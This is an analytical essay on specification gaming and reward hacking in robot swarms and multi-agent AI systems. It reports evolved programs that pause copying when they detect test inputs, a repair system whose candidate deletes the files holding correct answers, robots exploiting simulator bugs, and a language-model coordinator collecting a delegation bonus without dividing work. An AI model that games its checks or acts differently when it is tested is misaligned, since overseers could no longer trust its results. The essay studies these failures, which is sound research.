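The most direct way to detect whether a strategy depends on simulator errors is to run the same controller in simulation and on real robots. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared evolved neural networks with controllers that an algorithm assembled from ready-made modules, testing both on e-puck robots in two tasks, gathering and foraging. The neural networks scored higher in simulation but lower on the real robots, so anyone choosing by simulated score would have picked the worse method.

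Francesca's doctoral thesis compares this to overfitting in machine learning, where a very flexible model fits the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones. A neural network can represent a huge range of behaviours, including many that work only in the simulator. A controller built from a few fixed modules has less freedom to fit the simulator's quirks.

Hasselmann and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 20 e-pucks and five missions. They tested several evolutionary methods, from a basic one to some of the most advanced available, ten times each on every mission. They compared these with a modular method called Chocolate and a program that drove the robots around at random. Every evolutionary method clearly beat the random program in simulation but did only slightly better than it on real robots, where the differences between basic and advanced methods disappeared. Chocolate's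 performance dropped less, and it did much better than the evolutionary methods on the real robots.

The random program behaved almost identically in simulation and in reality, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate overall. Chocolate's results showed that real robots could do the missions. The evolved networks must therefore have depended on details that were wrong in the simulator. Sliding contact was probably one. Another was that simulated robots were more alike than real ones, whose sensors and motors differed slightly. The simulated robots circled in an orderly way, while some of the real robots followed squashed and irregular paths.

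A strategy that needs several robots can at least partly survive the transfer from simulation to real robots. In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, Jones, Winfield and colleagues ran the frisbee task with nine robots that evolved their controllers in simulations on their own processors. With one evolved controller, a single robot often ended up pushing the frisbee in a circle, but two robots together kept it moving in roughly the right direction, while the fixed collision avoidance helped them stay apart. In the last two minutes of that experiment, seven of the nine real robots were running this controller. The swarm moved the frisbee the right way at 20 per cent of a robot's top speed, compared with about 30 per cent in simulation.

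Over 20 such experiments, the average score was about 21 per cent in simulation and 9 per cent in reality. Jones and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in only two experiments and attribute the other differences to sampling error. But the real score was lower in 19 of the 20 experiments, which chance alone would almost never produce. The simulator may not be the cause, because the real robots were running a mixture of related controllers.

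### Boats on open water

Duarte, Costa and colleagues had more success in a harder setting, described in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2016). They evolved neural networks to control a swarm of up to ten boats, each 60 centimetres long, and tested them on a stretch of water connected to the Tagus river in Lisbon. The simulator represented the boats as circles on a flat surface and did not model fluid dynamics. Its rules of motion came from measurements of one real boat.

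For each task, the researchers tried the best three of ten evolved controllers, except in area monitoring, where they tried only the best. Most of the tests used eight boats.

| Task | Result on the water |
|---|---|
| Travel to a series of points | About the same as in simulation |
| Spread out until nearest neighbours are 20 metres apart | Average error of 2 metres for the best controller and much more for the others, compared with about 1 metre in simulation |
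| Gather in one cluster | One controller did better than in simulation, one worse and one about the same |
| Keep watch over an area | Better than in simulation |

A small modelling error undermined the strategy of the boats that spread out. In simulation, they held their positions by moving slowly in small circles. The real boats made larger circles, which carried them away from their places. All three controllers had looked equally good before the test. A modelling error also explains the better result in area monitoring, where some real boats were faster than the simulated ones and covered more water.

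The design of the task probably helped the transfer by avoiding the parts of group behaviour that are hardest to simulate. Duarte and colleagues multiplied every score by a safety factor of

S = 0.1 + 0.9 · min(3, d)/3,

where d is the smallest distance in metres between any two boats during the trial. A collision therefore cost a swarm 90 per cent of its score. The purpose was to protect the boats, but the rule also discouraged strategies that relied on contact. The boats located one another by broadcasting their satellite positions over Wi-Fi, which avoided the interference that occurs between infrared sensors.

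### Randomised simulation

Duarte and colleagues also varied the simulation from trial to trial, changing the number of boats, their starting positions and their top speed, and adding sensor errors and water currents. Quinn and colleagues had used the same remedy for the team of three that succeeded in all 100 of its trials on real robots.

Randomisation works by making an exploit unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a swarm gains 30 points by squeezing through a crowd when friction is low and loses 10 by getting stuck when friction is high. If the simulator always uses low friction, selection favours squeezing. If friction is low in only a fifth of the trials, the average effect is

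0.2 · 30 − 0.8 · 10 = −2 points,

and selection discards the habit. But if the designers vary friction only between low and very low, squeezing gains 30 points in every trial, and the randomised simulator rewards it as reliably as the fixed one did.

Designers can randomise only the features they think of, over ranges they consider plausible. Hasselmann and colleagues used random starting conditions and added noise with all their methods, but the neural networks still failed. Duarte and colleagues included currents in their variations, but the real boats drifted at 0.2 metres a second, twice the simulated speed. The real boats also differed in speed by up to 0.6 metres a second, compared with 0.1 in simulation. The controllers coped with these differences, although the simulation could not have guaranteed that they would.

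Variation can even help agents find an exploit. Baker and colleagues randomised the walls, boxes, starting positions and team sizes, and box surfing appeared in the most varied setting. When they removed the walls, the agents never got beyond the fourth stage. Every version of the arena contained the same faulty rule about forces, so varying the arena could not reveal the fault.

Adding more noise only partly solves the problem, because too much hides the differences between good and bad controllers. Jones used about ten times the noise measured in a single robot and left the best level as an open question. Duarte and colleagues describe an alternative by Koos and colleagues, who tested some controllers on real robots during evolution. They used a statistical model to estimate how well the others would transfer, then selected controllers based on both this estimate and the simulated score.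 Tests on real robots can reveal simulator errors that nobody thought to cover with noise, but they take robot time, which simulation was meant to save.

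## Whether these cases are specification gaming by the group

A robot that climbs a wall through a physics bug has gamed its task specification, but it needs no companions to do so. Other swarms failed without gaming anything, because the search stopped before it reached the behaviour that the formula rewarded most. A case counts as specification gaming by a group only if it meets three conditions:

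- The group scored well under the fitness function.
- It did not achieve the intended task.
- The failure lay in how the members' actions combined, and not in what any one of them did.

Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming covers the score and the intended task. The condition about combination distinguishes a group failure from several individual failures.

### Applying the conditions

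The fairest way to judge "scoring well" is to compare a swarm's score with the score that the intended behaviour would have earned. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A swarm that stands still when a moving flock would have scored higher therefore doesn't meet the definition, even if standing still is useless.

An unintended behaviour can be specification gaming even if it earns no more reward than the intended one. In one example, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which put that face about one block's height above the table, just as stacking would have. Both behaviours earned the same reward, and flipping was easier.

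Strategies often fail only partly at the intended task. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and a move by the Go program AlphaGo at the other. The move astonished human experts and was pivotal against the champion Lee Sedol. Many of the swarms fall between these two cases.

We have to look at each member separately to judge whether a failure lies in the combination of members. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of GPT-3.5 to respond to driving scenes with an emergency vehicle. One learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed a sensible rule, and only the mismatch between the rules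 blocked the road. But this was not specification gaming, because no score rewarded a blocked road.

### When one objective can be exploited in place of another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account of the gap between score and intention. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the training process uses instead. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

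J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards under the two functions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so an evolved controller is one. If the pair is hackable, a change of controller can raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Leaving something out of a score can therefore be harmless, depending on how much the omitted part is worth compared with what remains.

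The same comparison works for the robots that flocked with their immediate neighbours while the swarm split up. Here the local score is the proxy, and the whole-swarm score stands in for the true reward. In the earlier invented example, a single flock of 16 scored 2.7 locally and 3 overall. Two clusters of eight that drive apart but keep slightly closer spacing within each cluster might score 2.75 locally and only 1.5 overall. The two scores rank these outcomes in opposite orders, so the local score is hackable.

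Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a system may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. For a finite set of policies that do not all behave identically, an unhackable proxy with a somewhat different ranking always exists. The s-bots' strings of 192 digits encode a finite number of controllers, so the second result is the closer analogy, but it does not provide a way to find such a proxy. The proofs also assume a finite number of situations and a reward that adds up step by step, whereas robots move through continuous space and several of the fitness functions multiply terms over a whole trial. The definition of unhackability requires only two rankings, so it applies to any fitness function.

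A hackable formula need not lead to gaming. In the invented version of the light-seeking task with a weight of 0.75, a motionless cluster outscored a group that was just beginning to move, though a designer would probably have preferred the moving group. That reversal makes the formula hackable. But a well-organised flock scored higher than both, so a perfect search would have found what the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They point out that some reversals hardly matter, because a search is unlikely to find a complicated behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward.

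*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen baseline policy. In its driving example, the baseline is typical human driving. Whether a swarm counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the baseline. The split flocks kept most of their robots together on average, which is surely better than robots driving at random would manage, so they would not count as hacking against a random baseline. They did worse than the controller evolved under the whole-swarm score, so they would count as hacking if that controller were the baseline.

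### A mixed verdict

The table applies the three conditions to the earlier cases. A dash means that the question does not arise.

| Case | Scored well? | Achieved the intended task? | Failure in the combination? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots travelling in a line | Yes | Yes | – | Valid solution |
| Droppers and collectors on a slope | Yes | Yes | – | Valid solution |
| Two chasers and a blocker | Yes | Yes | – | Valid solution |
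| S-bots that gathered and then spun | Yes | In part | No, each robot spun | Wrong objective, gamed robot by robot |
| Slowly rotating clusters near a light, at a weight of 0.75 | Less than a flock | In part | – | Search fell short |
| Motionless clusters in the flocking task without a light | No | No | – | Search fell short |
| Robots that ran out of energy without finding the charger | No | No | – | Search misled by a deceptive score |
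| Flocks that stayed around their starting point | Yes | Only if travel was optional | No | Incomplete objective |
| Flocks that split under local scoring | Yes | Not in almost half the trials | Yes | Gaming by the group |
| Robots that neglected the large tokens | As individuals, not as a team | No | Yes | Conflict between members |
| Wall-climbing robots in NERO | Yes | No | No | Simulator exploit by single robots |
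| Seekers that rode on boxes | Yes | Disputed | No | Simulator exploit by one agent |
| Hiders that walled in the seekers | Yes | Yes, by an unplanned route | – | Disputed |
| Robots that slid past one another in simulation | In simulation | Not in reality | Perhaps | Undecided |
| Boats that drifted out of position | In simulation | Not on the water | No | Modelling error |
| Swarms evolved for novelty, survival or predictability | No task score | No task | – | Nothing to game |

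Only the split flocks clearly meet all three conditions. Each robot stayed near its neighbours and matched their heading, as the formula required, and the failure is visible only in the swarm as a whole. The designers must also have known what they wanted, since Trianni and López-Ibáñez describe flocking as a typical case in which people understand the desired group behaviour well but have no ready fitness function for it.

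Even this case is a weaker example of gaming than the flipped block, because the swarm stayed in one piece in more than half the trials, while the arm never stacked anything. Splitting also neither raised nor lowered the score, so someone who reserves "gaming" for behaviour that a score rewards could call the result an unpenalised failure. But the Lego reward didn't distinguish flipping from stacking either, and Krakovna and colleagues count flipping as gaming.

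The hiders are harder to classify. Their strategy protected the food, and it was more clearly collective than anything the flocks did because it needed three agents. It was a valid solution if the researchers wanted the food kept safe, but if they wanted to see agents build a fort while both teams played, the hiders avoided the task by immobilising their opponents.

One clear case among sixteen rows does not mean that group gaming is rare. Researchers chose these experiments for many reasons, and a collective failure is easy to miss if nobody measures the whole group.

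### The search, the controller and the group

Saying that a group games its score leaves open who or what is responsible. An evolved controller never receives its own score. Only the search that produces the controller responds to the score, while the behaviour appears in the group.

An anecdote from Lehman and colleagues shows why these need separating. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty computer programs by evolution, scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the test gave it and all its peers perfect scores. The peers had done nothing unusual, but they satisfied the scoring rule without repairing the program. Examining their behavior would not reveal the fault, which lay in how the test treated missing files.

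For a robot group, the practical consequences are similar. If a flock splits because the score does not account for splitting, replacing one robot will not help when all of them carry the same controller. The designer has to change the formula. "Gaming by the group" therefore best describes where the failure appears.

A natural objection is that these robots cannot game an objective because they do not represent one. Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student copying homework. The student knows what the teacher wants and avoids doing it, but no connection weight in an s-bot's controller represents gathering, the score or the designers' wishes.

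The reply is that the term describes a relation between score and intention. Krakovna and colleagues' definition refers to the specification and the intended outcome, and Skalse and colleagues' definition compares two rankings. Neither depends on what goes on inside the system, and Skalse and colleagues' examples differ widely in this respect. One is an evolved electronic circuit that had no representation of its task and picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillations. Another is universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings, which their staff understood well.

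Behaviour that looks calculated can also arise without any calculation. Charles Ofria, whose experiment Lehman and colleagues describe, wanted to prevent self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in an isolated environment and removed those that copied faster than their parents. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. This required no awareness of being tested, since any mutant that happened to stall on those inputs survived the test and then spread.

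The objection is still somewhat useful as a warning about prediction. A finished controller will not look for a new loophole when the old one closes, as a person who understood the rule and wanted to get round it would. If the developers of NERO had fixed the physics bug but kept the old controllers, the robots would presumably have kept wiggling against the walls. They learned to walk round the walls because evolution continued after the fix.

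### Whether a group can have a goal

Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals to a system only when this helps to predict what it will do. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and it requires no claim about consciousness or about what the system is made of. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a termite colony. Treating a single termite as if it aimed to build a mound might be unreasonable, but ascribing that goal to the colony could be a very good way to predict its behaviour.

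The team of three that travelled in a line is the best case for a group goal. An observer who knows only that the team "aims" to travel together can predict that a pair will wait for the third robot, that the line will move off again when someone puts a missing robot back, and that, after further evolution in an arena with walls, the team will somehow get away from a wall. Making the same predictions from three neural networks and their sensor readings would take far longer. The goal also belongs to the team more than to its members, since a lone robot drives in circles.

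The argument against attributing a goal to the group is that the goal sometimes predicts the wrong behavior. The evolved predators seemed to aim at catching their prey, but they never coped with one that always ran to the right. We would expect a team with that aim to try something else. A defender of group goals can answer that limited agents also fail, just as a beginner at chess wants to win and loses. But the more exceptions an observer has to add, the less the goal helps predict what the group does. The description "two chase and one stays in the prey's column" predicts both the predators' catches and their failures.

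A group goal explains the split flocks worst of all. If the swarm aimed to stay together, the separated halves should search for each other, but they drive on because they are out of each other's range. "Stay near your neighbours and face the same way" predicts the flocking and the splitting equally well, though that is a goal for each robot. Since the split flocks are the clearest example of gaming by a group, and the group has no goal worth ascribing to it, a group can game a score without being an agent in its own right.

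More capable systems might be different. Hammond and colleagues speculate that moderation programs on a social network, each built only to increase engagement or filter content, could together shift users' political views as if pursuing an aim. In 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, although they cite a swarm of simple termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central coordination.

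### Robots that exploited one another

Members of a group can also exploit one another while the scoring formula works as intended. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied this in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, using the robots that searched for food and could switch on a blue light.

The simulation had 100 groups of ten robots. After each generation, the best 200 of the 1,000 robots became parents, regardless of group, and the algorithm randomly assigned their offspring to new groups. At most eight robots in a group could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that drew others to the food was likely to feed less itself.

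In the first experiment, the robots could not control their lights, which flashed at random. As they became better at finding food and staying there, the area around it grew brighter, and other robots evolved to head for blue light. The light from the robots gathered at the food revealed its location, even though none of them was signalling.

In the second experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. The information the light gave about the food peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply. By the end, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near the food, though 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time. According to Mitri and colleagues, concealment stayed incomplete because fewer robots followed the light as it became less informative. A robot that lit up near the food therefore lost less, and selection against doing so weakened.

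The robots that kept their lights on and drove behind the food come from the same line of research, but the evidence for them is weaker. Lehman and colleagues cite a personal communication for that story, whereas the evidence that robots suppressed their light comes from 20 independent runs of 500 generations.

Robots that hid their lights deprived the others of information, but they did not game the score, because each robot was doing what its own score rewarded. The group had no shared task, and the robots competed as the experimenters had set them up to do.

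The robots that neglected large tokens are a closer comparison because their team did have something to lose. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reports that when the arena held only large tokens, the robots learned to push them together in all 20 runs. They were able to cooperate, but in the mixed arena a small token earned a robot one point, the same as a large one, and was easier to push.

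The group's total score distinguishes gaming by the group from exploitation among its members. A group that games a shared score gets a high total without doing what the designer wanted, whereas exploitation lets some members do well but lowers the total. A designer who wants the highest total but selects robots by their individual scores has chosen the wrong specification, and can correct it by selecting on the group's score instead.

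### Failures that involve several agents

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, looks at what happens when several systems each optimise an imperfect measure. He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some conditions harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. He lists five kinds:

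- Accidental steering, where agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate.
- Coordination failure, where agents with compatible goals still get in each other's way.
- Adversarial optimisation, where one agent exploits the weaknesses in another's model of the world.
- Input spoofing and filtering, where an agent feeds another false or selected evidence.
- Goal co-option, where an agent tampers with the system that another runs on.

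One of his models of accidental steering comes close to the split flocks. Each agent i raises its own measure, xᵢ, and cannot observe the others. All of them share the goal

G = a + Σx if Σx ≤ T, and G = a − Σx if Σx > T,

where a is a constant and T is a threshold. Suppose a is 0, T is 10 and there are six agents. If each sets its measure to 1.5, the total is 9 and so is G. If each raises it to 2, every individual measure improves, but the total reaches 12 and G drops to −12. No agent could have crossed the threshold alone with so small a step. Manheim compares this to fishing fleets in separate regions that together cause a fish population to collapse.

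The flocks' local score likewise contained no term for the state of the whole swarm. But Manheim's agents each pursue a separate measure, while the flocking robots shared one score. He also says that his list mainly concerns two parties, or harm from several individually benign agents, and leaves out coordinated action to manipulate a system. The list therefore does not cover a team that jointly exploits its shared score.

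Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it, as with the two driving models. Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for the others. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, for instance between pricing programs that keep prices high.

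Group gaming does not fit neatly into any of these. The robots in a split flock share one objective and achieve it, so by that objective they have not miscoordinated. They have no conflicting interests, and their designers wanted them to cooperate. The fault lies in the shared objective. This is also the usual problem with a single agent, but here the failure appears only in the group.

### A coordinator rewarded for delegating

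Current systems built from several language models offer a similar test. Kimi K2.5 (2026), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can act as a coordinator that splits a job into parts, creates helper agents and runs them in parallel. Moonshot trained only the coordinator and used fixed copies of earlier versions of the model as helpers, which made it easier to tell whether good results came from good coordination.

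At first, such a coordinator tends to do everything itself. Moonshot calls this "serial collapse" and describes it as a local optimum, much like the swarms that stood still. The developers therefore added a bonus for creating helpers, which opened a loophole. A coordinator could collect the bonus by starting many helpers without dividing the work in any useful way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such training, calls this "pseudo-parallelism" and gives the full reward as

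r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish.

The term r_perf measures success at the task, r_parallel rewards creating helpers, and r_finish rewards the share of helpers' subtasks that are completed. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

A hypothetical example shows what each part of the remedy does. Both weights start at 0.3. Useful delegation raises task success from 0.7 to 0.8, and idle helpers do not change it.

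| Coordinator's behaviour | Task success plus helper bonus | With the finishing term added | Both weights at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Four useful helpers, 90% of subtasks finished | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| Twenty aimless helpers, 10% finished | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| Twenty helpers with trivial subtasks, all finished | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.70 |

With the helper bonus alone, aimless delegation scores highest. Adding the finishing term makes useful delegation score higher than aimless delegation, but a coordinator that hands out trivial subtasks could still score highest. Once both weights reach zero, only success at the task counts, so useful delegation scores highest.

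Moonshot also limited the coordinator's "critical steps", a measure of elapsed time. For each stage of the work, this measure adds the coordinator's steps to those of the slowest helper. Suppose a job takes 40 steps. Four helpers that do ten steps each finish it in 11 critical steps, including one for the coordinator. If one helper does all the work while 19 others stop immediately, the total is 41, so the extra helpers save no time.

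Krakovna and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake in a boat-racing game. The designers gave the boat extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went in circles hitting the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In both cases, a reward meant to help the search changed which behaviour scored best. Reducing the weights to zero limits the damage because the temporary rewards are then absent from the final objective.

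Aimless delegation is gaming, because the coordinator collects a reward for parallel work without dividing the job usefully. It is less clearly gaming by the group. Although no helper does anything wrong and the waste appears only in how their work combines, one member chose that combination, and it was the only member that training could change. The flocks had no such member. Moonshot added the finishing term to prevent the behaviour, so the example is better evidence that developers recognised a loophole than of how often a coordinator would use it.

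The survey also lists free-riding, in which one agent contributes almost nothing but receives an equal share of the team's reward. Here one member exploits the others, and the team may still do its job. Kimi's helpers did not learn, so they could not have become free-riders.

Another failure in the survey comes closer to gaming by a group. When one language model grades the work of another from the same family, the two can drift together until the grades no longer distinguish good answers from bad. A high grade for poor work then depends on both models, since one produces the work and the other accepts it. A judge from a different family might restore the distinction, as scoring the whole swarm did between one flock and two.

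## What a fitness function specifies and what it leaves open

The split flocks did what their fitness function rewarded, and Ramos and colleagues reduced the splitting by changing the function. They had found the problem by counting the groups. Designers would prefer to write an adequate function at the start, but a fitness function only ranks outcomes within one set of conditions, which is much less than a full description of a task.

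### A ranking within one set of conditions

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a notation that keeps the parts of the problem separate. The true reward is r*, the proxy that the agent optimises is r̂, and the environment, ρ, determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. In these terms, evolution compares controllers by

J(π) = Σ ρ(o | π) · r̂(o),

where π is a controller and the sum runs over all possible outcomes o.

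Selection often uses J only to rank controllers. Dorigo and colleagues bred from the best 20 of 100 strings, so doubling every score would not have changed which strings were selected. The ranking depends on ρ as much as on the formula. In a different arena or simulator, the same formula may rank the same two controllers in the opposite order. The designer's preferences, r*, do not appear in the sum and affect the result only through what the designer managed to put into r̂ and ρ.

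### Different strategies with the same score

Kraus and Kuckling wanted three simulated robots to move as fast as possible and scored them on their average forward speed. A human operator demonstrated the behaviour with a command that made the robots drive straight until they met an obstacle, turn on the spot and set off again. Robots trained on the speed score by reinforcement learning usually drove in circles. At their top speed of 0.31 metres a second and top turning rate of 1.9 radians a second, such a circle has a radius of only about 16 centimetres.

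A robot circling at top speed scores as much as one crossing the arena at top speed. It has a slight advantage over the demonstrated behaviour because it never has to stop and turn at a wall. Circling satisfies the instruction to move fast, but it wouldn't help a designer who wanted the robots to patrol the arena.

Philosophers of science call a theory underdetermined when the available evidence fits a rival theory equally well. A score can underdetermine a task in the same way. Nobody could tell from the speed formula and the simulator alone whether the designers wanted robots that cover ground or robots that merely keep moving. A longer search would not settle the question, as with the split flocks.

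### Conditions that nobody tried

A controller's score measures its performance only in the conditions in which it was tested. Reynolds evolved flocks of simulated birds in tightly enclosed spaces full of obstacles. When he used the evolved settings in open space, small subflocks flew off in different directions and did not meet again.

His formula gave a bird the full spacing score if its nearest neighbour was between 2 and 4 body diameters away. A bird with only one companion could meet that condition, so the formula did not penalise the flock for splitting. The enclosed space probably kept the birds together during evolution and hid this omission.

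Adding trials in open space would therefore not have been enough, because two separate subflocks could still have scored as well as one flock. Randomised simulation has the same limit. It exposes controllers to more conditions, but selection can act against a failure only if the failure lowers the score.

### Requirements too obvious to write down

Designers also leave out requirements that every solution they imagine already meets. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives King Midas as an early example. He wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food and family.

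The flocking experiments had similar omissions. Ramos and colleagues' first formula did not require the flock to go anywhere, and Reynolds at first set no target speed. People usually picture a flock as travelling, so it is easy to forget to specify movement.

Writing a fitness function more carefully helps only up to a point. Designers can check the formula only for failures they think of, so they miss the omissions that matter most. An evolutionary search can find these omissions because it tries thousands of controllers without assuming how a normal flock behaves.

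### How much of the solution the score contains

A designer can put more of the expected solution into the fitness function. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) sorts the field's fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer had to know about the solution beforehand.

| Class | What earns fitness | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reproducing known correct outputs for given inputs | Very high |
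| Behavioural | Acting in ways the designer expects to help, such as turning when the front sensors detect something | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple ability at first, then more complex ones as the formula changes | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of behaviour and results, such as facing a light and reaching it | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | Success in surroundings that become more difficult | Moderate |
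| Competitive | Success against other evolving robots in the same arena | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | The final result alone, such as the number of objects in a nest | Very low |

They chose this measure to find out how much the robots had learned for themselves. If a formula rewards robots for turning when their front sensors respond, the robots learn to turn, but the designer has supplied the idea that turning avoids obstacles. Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common in the work they surveyed, and designers had arrived at them by trial and error.

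A designer can build assumptions about the solution into a fitness function without noticing. For example, a designer who wants robots to reach a light may reward them for getting closer to it, which assumes that the correct route always leads towards the light. In a building with corridors, the route may at first lead away from the light, and the function then penalises robots for taking it.

The classes cover only the fitness formula, and Nelson and colleagues note that designers also build in knowledge through their choice of sensors, training environments and starting conditions. Ferrante and colleagues' foraging score was aggregate, since it counted only deliveries, but they chose a sloped environment because they predicted it would favour dividing the work.

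### One foraging task scored two ways

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a designer wants four robots to bring items from the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. One possible fitness function gives a point for every delivery, while another gives a point for each step of the trip the designer has in mind: reaching the source, picking up an item there, carrying it down the slope and releasing it in the nest.

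| Strategy | Points for deliveries | Points for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Four generalists bring 80 items | 80 | 320 |
| Two droppers and two collectors bring 140 items | 140 | 282 |
| Robots carry one item out of the nest and back in 200 times | 200 | 200 |

The specialists earn 140 points for picking up items, 140 for releasing them and 2 for the droppers' climbs to the source. They earn nothing for carrying items down the slope, because the items slide down instead.

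A fitness function that counts deliveries ranks the division of labour above the generalists, even though the designer never thought of it, but it ranks a useless trick above both. Rewarding each step of the trip that the designer imagined puts the trick last. However, it also puts the generalists first and so discourages the division of labour, which is the better way of foraging. The division of labour loses points for the same reason as the trick, because it departs from the imagined trip.

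The designer could also count the items in the nest at the end of the trial, the aggregate formula Nelson and colleagues suggest for foraging. The trick would then earn one point and the specialists 140. A better measure of the same result may remove a loophole without prescribing any steps.

Scoring only results can also cause the bootstrap problem, as scoring survival alone would have done at the charging station. Neupane and Goodrich had this problem with 100 simulated agents in *Learning Swarm Behaviors using Grammatical Evolution and Behavior Trees*. In preliminary experiments, the task score alone did not produce the desired behaviour in a reasonable time, so they added rewards for exploring and for trying potentially useful activities.

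In *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, Divband Soorati and Hamann (2015) compared four of Nelson and colleagues' classes of fitness function on tasks that included avoiding obstacles and returning to a goal. They confirmed that including more prior knowledge can make it easier to evolve a solution. Kaiser and Hamann (2024) write in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* that a loose fitness function may produce unwanted behaviour, while one that rewards very specific features may exclude original solutions.

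Nelson and colleagues propose training robots with a tailored fitness function until they have some chance of completing the task, then switching to an aggregate function combined with competition between robots. The early rewards can still influence which strategies can evolve after the switch.

### A written objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers will make mistakes when they write a reward function. They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the conditions the designer had in mind. Trianni and López-Ibáñez take a similar view of evolved robots. They consider the behaviour to be the real objective and the fitness function only a means of obtaining it.

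The method assumes that designers tend to write formulas that work well in the training environment. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ]).

w̃ is the list of weights in the written reward, and w* is the list in the true one. The features φ record what the robot does in training when it follows the written reward, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. E[w* · φ] is the expected true value of that behaviour, and β measures how competent the designer is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of plausible true weights from the written ones.

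Suppose a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, in a training world that contains only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava. The written reward gives no reason to think that the designer's true reward penalises lava rather than ignoring it, because both would have led to the same behaviour in training.

The robot still needs a way to act on this uncertainty. In an invented example, the target is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1. A direct route takes three steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes seven steps and avoids it. If the lava could be worth −20, 0 or +20 points, the direct route scores −13, 7 or 27, and the detour always scores 3. A robot that chooses the route with the higher average score takes the direct route, which averages 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compare worst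 cases instead, so it takes the detour.

They tested the method with one simulated robot on a grid. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that inferred a range of rewards entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the designer had supplied no lava detector and the robot received only a list of 50 raw measurements for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the others because the true reward was harder to infer from labels than from raw measurements.

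### What this would mean for a group's score

An evolved neural network doesn't contain the formula used to score it, so in evolutionary robotics the search procedure would have to account for different interpretations of the objective. It could score each controller under several plausible formulas and use the lowest score as the controller's fitness. In the earlier invented example, the lower of the local and whole-swarm scores is 2.7 for a single flock and 1.5 for two clusters driving apart, so selection would favour the single flock.

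This only works if someone has put the whole-swarm formula on the list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their method cannot be expected to perform well unless the candidates include the true reward or something close to it.

A more serious difficulty is that Ramos and colleagues' swarms split during evolution itself. Inverse reward design assumes that the written formula leads to good behaviour in the training conditions, and here it did not. Someone applying the method literally would take the splits as evidence that the designers did not mind them. The method is meant for conditions that nobody tried, so it has little to offer when a formula fails in the conditions it was written for.

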